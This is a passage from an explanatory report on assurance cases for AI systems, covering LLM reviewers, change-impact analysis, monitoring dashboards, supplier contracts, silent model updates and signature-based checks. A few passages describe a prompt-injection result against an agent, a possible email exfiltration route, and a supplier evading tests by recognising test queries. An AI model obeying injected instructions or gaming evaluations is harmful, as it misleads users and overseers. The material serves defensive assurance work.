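| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 |

Better instructions helped every model, but the overall scores overstate how well the models did. Their reviews were well explained but much less useful to someone who had to improve the case. Even DeepSeek-R1, the best model, scored only 2.68 for usefulness.

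The models also graded the cases. Their average grades were similar and mostly near the middle of the scale, but they agreed on individual grades only about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between −0.16 and 0.15, so a model's grade is no basis for accepting a case.

The models did best on structure. In one review, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicate labels in the pump's argument. DeepSeek-R1 found that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no evidence under it. But all four models missed some unsupported goals and duplicate labels, and sometimes invented facts. Gemini reported that a second goal, with the same label as the overinfusion goal, also lacked evidence, although it had some. An ordinary program can find every duplicate label, so there is little reason to use a language model for that.

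The models did worst when the answer lay in documents that the researchers couldn't supply, such as the reports behind a context element, and they flagged this missing information as a problem. DeepSeek-R1 also flagged that a self-driving system's test logs would not support two goals if the logs covered too few situations. That concern is reasonable, but it becomes a defeater only if someone checks the logs and finds that they do.

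For the flawed argument about the detector, a division of labour might look like this:

| A model could find from the text | A reviewer needs facts about the system or its use |
|---|---|
| "Safe" and "normal weather" have no definition | How much glare, rain and dirt the cars will meet |
| The rain evidence names a different release | Whether the change between releases affects rain |
| No goal mentions position | How large a position error the decision software can tolerate |
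| The author lists no defeaters | What the test drivers saw and didn't write down |

A capable model may have learned that camera images deteriorate in low sun, but the diagram doesn't show that the test team always finished before sunset. Giving the model the logs and maintenance records would help, but people would still have to report what nobody recorded.

The study has no agreed list of the real weaknesses in each case, so it can't show what share of them the models found. It also has no human reviewers for comparison. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the lack of documents would affect a stronger model too.

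Later work deals mostly with related tasks. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) covers methods for predicting missing links and distinguishing human-written cases from generated ones. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) warns that models that rely on general knowledge instead of the product's documents can produce well-formed but unsound arguments.

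Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, trained small classifiers to rate 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written about a car's cruise control and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two human reviewers had already rated how well each defeater identified a flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. They often disagreed. When rating the reasons in the cruise-control set, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, which is no better than chance.

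The classifiers reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84 when compared with both reviewers together. Against one reviewer at a time, the main version scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave its top mark in 92% of its ratings, while the two reviewers did so in 55% and 68% of theirs. A high score against either reviewer was unlikely because the test set consisted largely of defeaters on which the two had disagreed. Still, a filter that approves nearly everything saves little work, and Rohlinger and colleagues accept that it sometimes misses risks specific to the system.

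In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for scientific support for these uses. Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definite answer needs more research. For now, a model's review is best treated as a list of questions. Assessors should review the argument themselves before reading the list, because otherwise they may not look for weaknesses it omits.

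### The charge of confirmation bias

Some critics think the problems begin before any review, with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised the use of safety cases in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and summarised the objections in a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

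An author who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons that it is, and Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias. Regulators would also need to understand whatever kind of argument a company chose. Leveson describes a European regulator who found companies' systems too complex to understand and so accepted their risk calculations, but couldn't explain how anyone would know the calculations were right.

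The approach also takes many people. By Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson prefers rules based on past experience, and argues in another message that following a required process leaves no room for choosing favourable evidence.

Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety regime after Piper Alpha, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). Wilkinson accepts that the bias is real and says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge cases so rigorously. Prescriptive rules also rest on the claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, and someone has to justify that claim.

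In the mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why assessors in civil aviation, which Leveson cites as a success, don't suffer badly from the same bias. A post titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author had seen no systematic bias among assessors.

These replies weaken the claim that the bias is specific to safety cases. They don't remove the danger, because the replies about assessors are personal impressions, and people are poor judges of their own bias. Leveson's point about staff is harder to answer, since a regulator without enough experts can't provide the challenge Wilkinson relies on. Prescriptive rules need fewer inspectors, but they have to be based on experience, and there is little experience with learned detectors.

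Hawkins accepts the criticism and proposes that assurance-case authors develop the argument one level at a time, looking for challenges and dealing with them before going further. In an example about an insulin pump, the author investigates the claim that the pump is adequately safe instead of assuming it is true. Hawkins also separates the argument about hazards from the reasons for trusting that argument, so that pages about staff training don't hide an uncontrolled hazard. The example shows how to apply the method but doesn't measure whether authors who use it become less biased.

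### Evidence that assurance cases improve safety

Leveson's other objection is that supporters have not shown that safety cases work better than the alternatives. Leveson also wrote in 2011 that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data doesn't support the claim. But the series Wilkinson cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so it can't show what changed when safety cases were introduced. Leveson's example of civil aviation has a similar weakness, because airlines differ from oil platforms in many ways besides their regulation.

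The most favourable evidence in Wilkinson's reply is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the British regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, preparing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered the benefits that people in the industry perceived, so it does not show how many accidents the cases prevented.

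Several supporters, including Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, now concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study these three found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. Other accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

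Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also explain why better evidence that safety cases work is hard to get. Few safety cases are public, data is hard to share, and there is little funding for research that takes so much work. Senior managers are also unlikely to approve doing the same safety work twice to compare two methods. Wilkinson adds that major accidents are too rare to provide much data. Most other safety methods lack such proof. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore recommend observing how engineers use safety cases and comparing the cases with specific alternatives. If the benefit comes from engineers thinking harder about their system, a tool that writes the case for them could remove it.

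An accountable owner can't wait for those studies, but can test the reviewers by having someone outside the review team plant ten faults in a copy of the detector's case, such as a test report for the wrong release, a missing hazard and an average that hides a bad result. If the reviewers find only the wrong release numbers, their approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Even reviewers who find all ten faults may miss a danger that nobody thought to plant.

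## Keeping the case valid as the system changes

Suppose further tests show that the reviewers were right about low sun, and release 4.2 of the detector misses too many signs when the sun is behind them. The engineers add 3,000 low-sun images to the development data and retrain the detector to produce release 4.3. The new release may be better, but the owner approved a case about release 4.2, so the team has to work out which parts of that case still hold.

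*ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for assurance cases, cites an earlier finding that engineers assess the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which artifacts support which claims.

### Change-impact analysis

Change-impact analysis means tracing a change to every claim it could affect. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide the work into five steps:

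1. Notice that something has changed, such as the design, the regulations or the way people use the system.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or context in the GSN diagram that the change challenges.
3. Follow the links from there to everything the change might affect.
4. Choose a repair, such as new evidence, a narrower context or a weaker claim, and check it for side effects.
5. Rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

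A challenge to a test report spreads up to the claims it supports, while a challenge to a context or assumption also spreads down to everything that inherits it. Extending the operating context can therefore undermine more of the case than changing the model does. If the owner allows the car onto 60 km/h roads, its stopping distance rises from 38 to 51 metres. The 40-metre deadline is then too short, so results measured against it can't support the wider claim, even though every file's fingerprint still matches.

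The links show only what a change might affect, so an engineer has to decide which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change. The diagram also omits links between pieces of evidence, such as the link between a fault tree and new data on how a component fails, which may invalidate the tree.

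An assurance case is easier to maintain if it includes margins and independent evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a reactor's control system must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and tests give 2.4. When engineers find a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim with a margin of 2.6 seconds. The detector's road test has no such margin, so a single miss discovered later among its 15,000 approaches would defeat the claim.

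| Change | What to re-examine | What often survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The data argument and every result measured on the old model | The hazard analysis and safety requirements |
| New confidence threshold | Rates of missed and false signs | Average precision, which covers all thresholds |
| New prompt for a language model | All tests of behaviour under the old prompt | Records of how the developer trained the model |
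| New tool for an agent | The system boundary, the hazards and any claim that the agent cannot do something | Evidence about parts of the system the tool cannot affect |
| Wider operating context | Every claim beneath the context description | Results that support the old, narrower claim |

If the team changes the threshold, it may be able to recalculate the results without a new test. If the logs contain every box that scored above the old threshold, the team can work out which signs a higher threshold would lose. It can work out what a lower threshold would add only if the software also saved the boxes it rejected.

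### One retraining, artifact by artifact

The table follows release 4.3 through the detector's artifact hierarchy.

| Artifact | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log, vehicle requirements (A), detector requirements (E) | Survives | A missed stop sign is as dangerous as before |
| Measurable requirements (H) and their justification (J) | Survives, with a check | The simulations may have assumed the old model's pattern of errors |
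| Data requirements (L) and their justification (M) | Argue again | The team must explain why 3,000 low-sun images are enough |
| Verification images 5.1 (P) | Argue again | Developers may have seen them while diagnosing the fault |
| Reasons for choosing the tests (AA) | Argue again | The old tests overlooked low sun |
| Platform validation report (FF) | Survives, with a check | The car's computer is the same, but the new model must fit its limits |
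| Development log (U), internal tests (X), test record 117 (Z), integration record 31 (HH) | Expires | They describe the old model |
| Road test logs | Expires | The cars ran release 4.2 |

The team keeps expired records in the archive because it needs them to compare the releases. It should compare the releases sign by sign to find any sign that the old model detected and the new one misses.

If the developers found the low-sun problem by studying failures in the verification images, those images are no longer a hidden test, even though a program that compares versions would report that they haven't changed. They can join the development data, and the separate verification group has to collect new images.

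The road test takes the most work to replace, at about 30,000 miles. As with the security patch, the team can first replay the old recordings through the new release, but these include only 40 approaches in low sun. Even if the new model handles all 40, its failure rate in those conditions could still be about 7%, so the replay can't show that the retraining worked. The replay may also make the new model look better than it is, because the car slowed down once release 4.2 had reported a sign. A model that is slower to detect the sign would therefore get more images per metre than if it were controlling the car itself.

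### Artifact trees

Software can find many of the changed files. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Argawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA), which uses the recorded links between artifacts to compare an approved version of a system with a new one. It displays the differences in a "Delta Tree" and recommends updates to the safety case. The researchers tried it on Dronology, a system that coordinates small drones. In a user study, SAFA helped people identify changes that might affect safety.

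Safety engineers also need to know why a change was made, but the developers who know the reason often don't maintain the case. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) therefore proposes adding the reasons for each change to the case. Engineers can then see which risk the change reduces and consider how it could affect safety.

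SAFA automates the comparison, but people still decide whether a difference matters. Comparing files is less informative for a learned model than for ordinary code. An engineer can read a changed line of code, but retraining may alter millions of weights. A list of the changed weights wouldn't show that the detector now handles low sun. The useful differences are in the data, settings and test results.

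### Reusing a case across product variants

A carmaker may sell the same car with different cameras, or with and without a map of junctions. Such a family of products is a software product line, and ten optional features can give up to 1,024 products. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) write one case for the whole family and label each claim with the features it applies to.

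After a change, their method gives each part of the case one of three labels for each group of products. "Reuse" means that the support still holds, "revise" means that it doesn't, and "recheck" means that the software can't determine which. The software first works down the case, updating claims and checking whether each step of the argument is still complete. It then works up from the evidence, giving each claim the worst label among the parts that support it. "Revise" counts as worse than "recheck".

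The researchers tested this on a family of drug infusion pumps. The claim was that a pump stops delivering the drug as soon as an alarm sounds. They added an option for users to set the infusion rate, and a history screen on pumps that have a display, which raised the number of valid feature combinations from 20 to 25. For pumps without a display, all the support for the claim still held. For existing pumps with a display, the automated proof about their design had to be rechecked. Pumps with the rate-setting option had an alarm that the argument didn't cover. So the maker could release the unaffected pumps at once and hold back the others.

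The method relies on formal templates, which are argument steps whose logic engineers have checked in advance. If someone wrote a step by hand, the software marks it and everything beneath it "recheck". Much of the detector's case would get that label, because no template can establish that the test routes represent the intended roads. The label would be correct but would save little work. Murphy and colleagues wrote the partial pump case themselves to demonstrate the method, and call for trials with industrial engineers.

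### Cases linked to live metrics

Comparing versions of a system does not help when only its operating context changes. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) notes that such a change also requires new assurance, and that repeatedly revising the case by hand is a burden.

Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to current measurements, partly in response to suppliers who update a model without notice. In their design, a "builder" imports risk assessments, test results and monitoring data, and updates the case after each round of design or testing. A "validator" lets a government body or accredited third party check the case, and a "registry" stores the approved versions.

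The builder can replace last month's detection rate with this month's, but it cannot check whether the new sample included any driving in low sun. Automatic updates should therefore produce a draft, which becomes the approved case only after someone checks that the new figures support the same claims.

### Choosing measures and triggers

A team can choose what to monitor by going through the assumptions in the case. Each assumption needs an observable sign that it has failed, a person or team who watches for that sign, and a response agreed in advance. The thresholds here are examples.

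| Assumption | Sign of failure | Who watches | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 sign in 5,000 | 10 misses in 50,000 approaches | Engineering team | Check the recordings; restrict use if the misses are real |
| Drivers take over in low sun | Over 1% of requests go unanswered for three seconds | Safety engineers | Switch the function off in low sun |
| The road test resembles real use | Night driving is half as common again as in the test | Case author | Recalculate the failure rate; add night tests |
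| Attackers are not altering signs | Three cars miss the same sign in a day | Security team | Inspect the sign and warn other cars |
| Cars run the tested software | A car reports an unapproved fingerprint | Engineering team | Disable the function in that car |

The first row needs an independent data source, because a detector does not record the signs it misses. The team could compare the detector's reports with a surveyed map of stop signs.

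The threshold of ten misses balances false alarms against the risk of overlooking a bad detector. In 50,000 approaches, a detector twice as good as the limit would average five misses and reach ten by chance about 3% of the time, while one twice as bad would average 20 and reach ten more than 99% of the time. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 30 miles a day, makes 50,000 approaches in just over three days. The better detector would therefore cause three or four false alarms a year, which is tolerable if the first response is only to check recordings.

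The second row guards against a failure that Kelly and McDermid describe. Train drivers can get into the habit of cancelling a warning buzzer without thinking if it sounds too often. The equipment still works, but the drivers no longer respond to it as the case assumed.

Gohar and colleagues want each defeater's record to include any monitoring arrangements and triggers for re-evaluation. They also point out that continuous assurance systems depend on predefined triggers and do not support changes of context. The owner still needs regular reviews in which people look for changes that no measure would detect.

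### Why a dashboard can stay green

Suppose the map supplier starts updating its map from the cars' own reports and deletes any sign the cars no longer detect. Signs that the detector consistently misses then disappear from the map, along with the evidence of the misses, so the dashboard figures improve even as the detector gets worse. The case depended on the map being independent of the detector, and nobody was monitoring whether that assumption still held.

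A dashboard can also hide a failure it has measured. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a framework for continuous assurance of AI agents, based on how security teams monitor their controls. The framework breaks a claim into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a success rate, and each level above takes a weighted average of the results below it. Every level has its own pass mark, and the top score is shown as green, amber or red.

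In a small example about model drift, the risk has a score of 0.90 and fails because its pass mark is 0.95. The claim above it has the same score but is green because its threshold is 0.90.

A longer example concerns an invented firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper:

```
Data protection:     0.85   pass mark 0.80   passes
Resistance to abuse: 0.77   pass mark 0.80   fails

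Overall: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 ≈ 0.818    pass mark 0.80
Result:  "Green with Exceptions"
```

The second branch failed because automated attacks got malicious instructions past the agent in three of ten attempts, and a real attacker could keep trying.

A high score in one branch can hide an even worse weakness in another. If the data branch rose to 0.95, the overall score would still pass even if two-thirds of attacks succeeded. Better file labels would offset weaker resistance to attack, although the two protect against different things. The scores have no common unit, unlike the prices on a supermarket bill, to which Lupo and colleagues compare their total.

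They recognise that averages can mask failures, so they record each failed branch as an exception and require someone to fix it. This helps if the person who approves the system reads the exceptions. The pump study uses a safer rule, which gives a claim the worst label among its supports. Under that rule, the claim about PolicyHelper would fail.

Neither rule detects a missing branch. Suppose the firm lets PolicyHelper send email. None of the seven tests covers email, so all seven scores could stay the same while an attacker uses the agent to send confidential files outside the firm. Adding a tool should therefore turn the top claim amber until someone has revised the list of risks.

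### How far researchers have tested continuous assurance

Lupo and colleagues rated 13 existing frameworks on a scale they designed. They judged that their own framework met their standard for continuous assurance in governance, operations and auditing together, and that none of the 13 did. The comparison shows that their design has the features they consider necessary, but not that it catches more failures than periodic reviews. They disclose the risk of bias in the scale and note that the worked example covers only one company's products. The framework assumes that test results are honestly reported and of good quality, and they leave a working reference implementation to future work.

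The proposal is meant to suit agents that exist for only seconds, but the example doesn't include one. An agent that takes 20 actions and stops provides at most 20 observations. Even if no action fails, and treating the actions as independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. Useful evidence would have to combine many runs, which is valid only if they had the same model, prompt, tools and permissions and did similar work. An owner who wants continuous assurance therefore needs a record of each run's configuration before relying much on a combined score.

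## Using evidence supplied by other organisations

A team that builds its own detector can record every configuration and look up any log, but a carmaker that buys one may receive only a model file, a specification and a test report, while the supplier keeps the training images and the records of failed experiments. The carmaker is still responsible for the claim that the car reports stop signs in time, so it has to base part of its assurance case on work it can't fully inspect.

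### Contracts between modules

A **modular assurance case** divides the argument into parts that different organisations can write and maintain. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) assigns the claims by role. A supplier makes claims about its component, a manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an operator claims the same for its actual use of the system.

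The supplier can't make the manufacturer's claim because it doesn't know where its product will be used. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) describes this limit for factory sensors, which many customers use in different ways. The supplier can guarantee certain properties of the sensor, but the integrator, the organisation that combines the components, must identify the hazards in its own factory and show that the combination controls them.

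An **assumption-guarantee contract** connects the modules. The supplier guarantees a property of its component if certain assumptions about everything outside it hold. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) gives each component a module containing the argument that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Separate linking modules contain the arguments that one party's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. If the carmaker replaces its camera, the detector's module remains valid, and the team only has to argue again that the camera meets the detector's assumptions.

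The same researchers had first tried to write a single argument for an autonomous ferry. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report that it needed too many nodes and dependencies, and that the companies involved didn't necessarily want to show one another all the details. For the modular version, they give reviewers two questions:

- For each component, could the guarantee fail even if every assumption is true?
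- For each link, could one party's guarantee be true while the other party's assumption is false?

The ferry contracts show why the first question is useful. The motion planner assumes that it receives "all estimated obstacle state data", and the component that watches the water guarantees to provide such data. Read literally, neither statement covers a kayak that the sensors never detected, so the ferry could hit the kayak even if every assumption held. The published contracts are only an outline, and the full versions may cover this case.

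Contracts don't show that anyone has listed all the assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave that to experts on each component. Both work for DNV, which sells assurance services. They argue that engineers will find their method easier to use than an earlier one based on the same kind of contract, but report no measurements to support this.

### A match and a mismatch

Suppose a supplier offers a road-sign model under this invented contract:

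```
GUARANTEE     The model recognises each stop sign in an image taken at
              least 45 m away, with a position error of at most 1 m.
              It fails to do so on no more than 1 approach in 5,000
ASSUMPTION 1  A stop sign 60 m away is at least 20 pixels wide
ASSUMPTION 2  The camera delivers at least 30 sharp frames a second
ASSUMPTION 3  The conditions are those in version 3 of the context
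              description
```

The carmaker needs a report before the car is within 40 metres of the sign. The car's computer reports the sign at most 0.3 seconds after the image is taken. At 50 km/h the car covers at most 4.2 metres in that time, so the report arrives when the sign is still at least 40.8 metres away, which leaves a margin of 0.8 metres. The position error is also within the car's limit of 1.2 metres, so the supplier's guarantee meets the carmaker's need.

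The carmaker must also show that its camera satisfies the supplier's assumptions. The images are 1,920 pixels wide, and a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide. Near the centre of the image, the geometry is:

```
focal length in pixels = half the image width / tan(half the viewing angle)
sign width in pixels   = focal length × real width / distance

60° lens:  960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663     1,663 × 0.75 / 60 ≈ 21 pixels
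90° lens:  960 / tan 45° = 960         960 × 0.75 / 60 = 12 pixels
```

A camera with a 60-degree lens satisfies the first assumption. If the car's designers switch to a 90-degree lens to capture cyclists beside the car, a stop sign doesn't reach 20 pixels wide until it is 36 metres away, when the car has already passed its deadline. The supplier's test report is still true and the model's fingerprint still matches, but the guarantee no longer applies to this car.

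McGeorge and Glomsrud describe two ways to close such a gap. The carmaker can improve the component that falls short, for example by fitting a camera with more pixels. Or the supplier can relax its assumption, but only after showing that the model recognises signs 12 pixels wide.

Some assumptions are beyond the control of any component. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if it can detect body heat through clothing, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear. The manufacturer's assurance case then relies on a dress code, and a reviewer should ask who enforces it.

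A single guarantee for all conditions can also hide a mismatch. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions. They tested an object detector on a public set of driving images, where it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. It also found 65% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few people, the true rate in those conditions could be from about 8% to 45%, if the detections were independent, but even 45% is well below the overall 65%.

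Separate guarantees for each condition show the integrator where a component is weak and where there is little evidence. They depend on someone recording the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy group, the detector's performance in fog looked better than it was. Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts from several components to future work.

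### A cause of failure that neither module reveals

Suppose the carmaker adds a second detector from another supplier as a backup. The first misses one sign in 5,000 and the second misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in 500,000 approaches.

However, both suppliers started from the same public model, which had learned from images where nobody had labelled stop signs half hidden by leaves. If the second detector misses half of the signs that the first one misses, both miss the sign once in 10,000 approaches, 50 times as often as estimated. Both suppliers' guarantees are still true. Neither module mentions the other detector, and each supplier may treat its choice of starting model as a trade secret. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that robots or sites that share a saved version of a model can fail together in a similar way.

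The carmaker can ask both suppliers to give an assessor the fingerprints of their starting models and datasets. It can also run both detectors on the same difficult images, which requires no access to training data. Suppose the first detector misses 40 signs and the second misses 1% of all the signs. If the misses were independent, the second detector would miss about 0.4 of those 40 on average. If it misses 20 of them, the carmaker can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both detectors miss the same sign.

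### A model behind a hosted service

The carmaker might also use a general-purpose model to label photographs of unusual signs for its map of junctions. It sends the images over the internet to another company, which runs the model and returns text. Because the carmaker never holds the model file, it can't compute the file's fingerprint. The other company may withhold its training data and can change the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or how it routes requests. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of such a system, unlike an aircraft maker, can no longer freeze the configuration it assured.

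*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. It defines a "silent update" as a change in behaviour that the provider doesn't disclose. Seven of the nine developers published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. A single rater scored the companies using public information. A large customer may be able to find out more under a private contract.

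Unintended changes can cause problems too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests without any change to the interface that customers used.

**Contract terms.** The carmaker can require notice of changes, continued access to the old version and compensation if the supplier breaks these promises. These terms give it legal rights, but they are not evidence that the supplier is complying. Abraham and Bucknall found that the standard terms of six of the nine developers had clauses on benchmarking or competitive use that may discourage outside evaluation. The carmaker should therefore get explicit permission to test for safety.

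**Version pinning.** Customers pin a version by requesting a specific dated model instead of a general name that the supplier can point to newer models. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. All nine developers had dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin. Pinning protects the carmaker from routine upgrades if the supplier honours it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that users cannot practically verify that a pinned model stays the same.

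Chishti and colleagues recommend that the integrator write down the behaviour it needs, group its own tests by risk and block an update if any group falls below its threshold. They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models and found formatting failures that an overall score could hide. A database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. The failure could also be due to chance, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and the model's answers vary. They acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition.

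Suppose the hosted model used for the junction map normally mislabels 1% of images. Each night the carmaker tests it on 1,000 images drawn from a large labelled collection, and 20 or more errors trigger an alarm. The test raises a false alarm about once a year and has a 98% chance of detecting a change that triples the error rate. But if only 16% of requests go to a model with triple the error rate, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 13, and the alarm sounds on about one night in 20. The carmaker should therefore keep new labels out of the map until someone has checked any that remove a stop sign.

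Other tests look for a change in the model itself. *Log Probability Tracking* can detect a single step of further training when a service returns the probabilities of its output tokens. Detecting a change doesn't show whether it matters for safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that testers must balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with suppliers who send some requests to a cheaper model. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the answers slightly, while substitution adds individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model.

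A dishonest supplier can evade testing by recognising test questions and sending only those to the advertised model (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). The carmaker can make this harder by mixing its test images with ordinary requests.

An outside certifier may see training records and internal tests that the supplier of a model won't show its customers. The certificate shows what the certifier found about one version of the model at one time, but not whether a carmaker using the model is sending its requests to that version.

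| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier's duties and the carmaker's remedies | Whether the supplier is complying |
| Version pinning | Which version the carmaker requested | Whether the supplier serves it, with unchanged filters and software |
| Integrator's own tests | How the service behaved on those inputs at that time | Rare failures, changes since the test, and the cause of any change |
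| Outside certification | What a certifier found about the version it examined | Whether that version is the one in use, and suits this use |

### Signatures and provenance records

The carmaker has more options with the road-sign model because it has the file. To make a digital signature, the supplier computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that fingerprint and that the file hasn't changed since. If someone steals the private key, their signatures will also pass the check.

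A signed provenance record adds the file's history. For instance, the supplier might state that it trained model 9c41 on dataset 7.3 with version 2.0 of its training script. The carmaker can check who made the statement, but not whether it is true. The same applies to a signed model card or bill of materials.

The supplier's signature also stops being useful when the carmaker converts the model to run on the car's computer, because the converted file, e07b, has a different fingerprint. The carmaker has to record the conversion and sign the new file itself.

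### Checking a file with Sentry

A signature protects users only if they check it, which can be slow for a large model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, speed up the check by running it on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. They assume that an attacker can alter a model or dataset at any time before it reaches the GPU's memory, whether on its way to the user, on a file-sharing site or on the user's own disk. They also assume that the signer, the user and the system that links keys to identities are secure. Sentry therefore guards against tampering with the supplier's file, but not against a dishonest supplier.

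The check of a model has four steps:

1. Sentry divides the model's weights into blocks on the supplier's GPU, computes a short code for each block and combines the codes into one fingerprint.
2. The supplier signs a record that contains the fingerprint, with a key linked to its identity.
3. The carmaker loads the model into its own GPU, where Sentry computes the fingerprint again.
4. Sentry checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

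For a dataset, Sentry computes a code for each image as it loads and keeps a running total for each source. The order of the images doesn't affect the total, so developers can shuffle them as usual. But the total is complete only after the last image, so a developer who trains on the images as they load won't discover tampering until the end of the first pass and must then discard that training.

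Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to fingerprint a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast, depending on the model and the type of fingerprint. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, which takes up 8.6 gigabytes, it needed 54 megabytes of extra memory. Signing the record took about 9 milliseconds. In one test on small colour photographs, authentication took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing the data, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. The records made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger.

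Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and 1.6 billion parameters is small for a current language model. In a car, a check at every start would catch a replaced model file. But it would accept an old release with a known fault, because the supplier's signature on that release is still valid, so the car also needs a current list of approved releases.

### Checking a supplier's measurements with Laminator

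*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where a supplier may lie about a model's accuracy, training or outputs. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program ran there. Duddu and colleagues assume the supplier controls everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The relying party has to trust the processor's manufacturer and any organisation that vouches for a dataset.

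To attest to an accuracy score, the supplier and the carmaker follow these steps:

1. The supplier loads the model, the test images and a measuring script into the protected environment.
2. Laminator computes fingerprints of the model and the images as it reads them.
3. The script runs the model on the images and calculates the score.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the score to those fingerprints and to a fingerprint of the program that produced it.
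5. The carmaker checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys and confirms that it has approved that program for accuracy claims.

Similar programs attest to a dataset's make-up, a model's training and individual outputs. A supplier could use the dataset program to show that 20% of its training images are labelled "night" without revealing any of them. The program only counts labels, so it would also count a daytime image mislabelled "night".

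Attestation added at most 2.05% to the time needed to analyse a dataset, 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for accuracy tests. The baseline was the same work running in a protected environment without attestation, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the environment itself.

Attesting to individual outputs took far more time, adding between 40% and nearly 4,000% to the processing time. Duddu and colleagues reduced this by having the hardware attest once to a signing key, which the program then uses to sign each output. Based on their timings, this method added 17% to 117%, although the paper lists the results as 0.17 to 1.17 in a row labelled as percentages. A hardware attestation takes 23 to 32 milliseconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second produces an image every 33 milliseconds. A separate hardware attestation for every frame would leave the detector at most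 10 milliseconds to process each one, so the carmaker would do better to sign a batch of results.

The experiments ran on ordinary processors and used small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters. One text model with only 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train. Duddu and colleagues planned to add support for GPUs with protected environments, which would make larger models practical.

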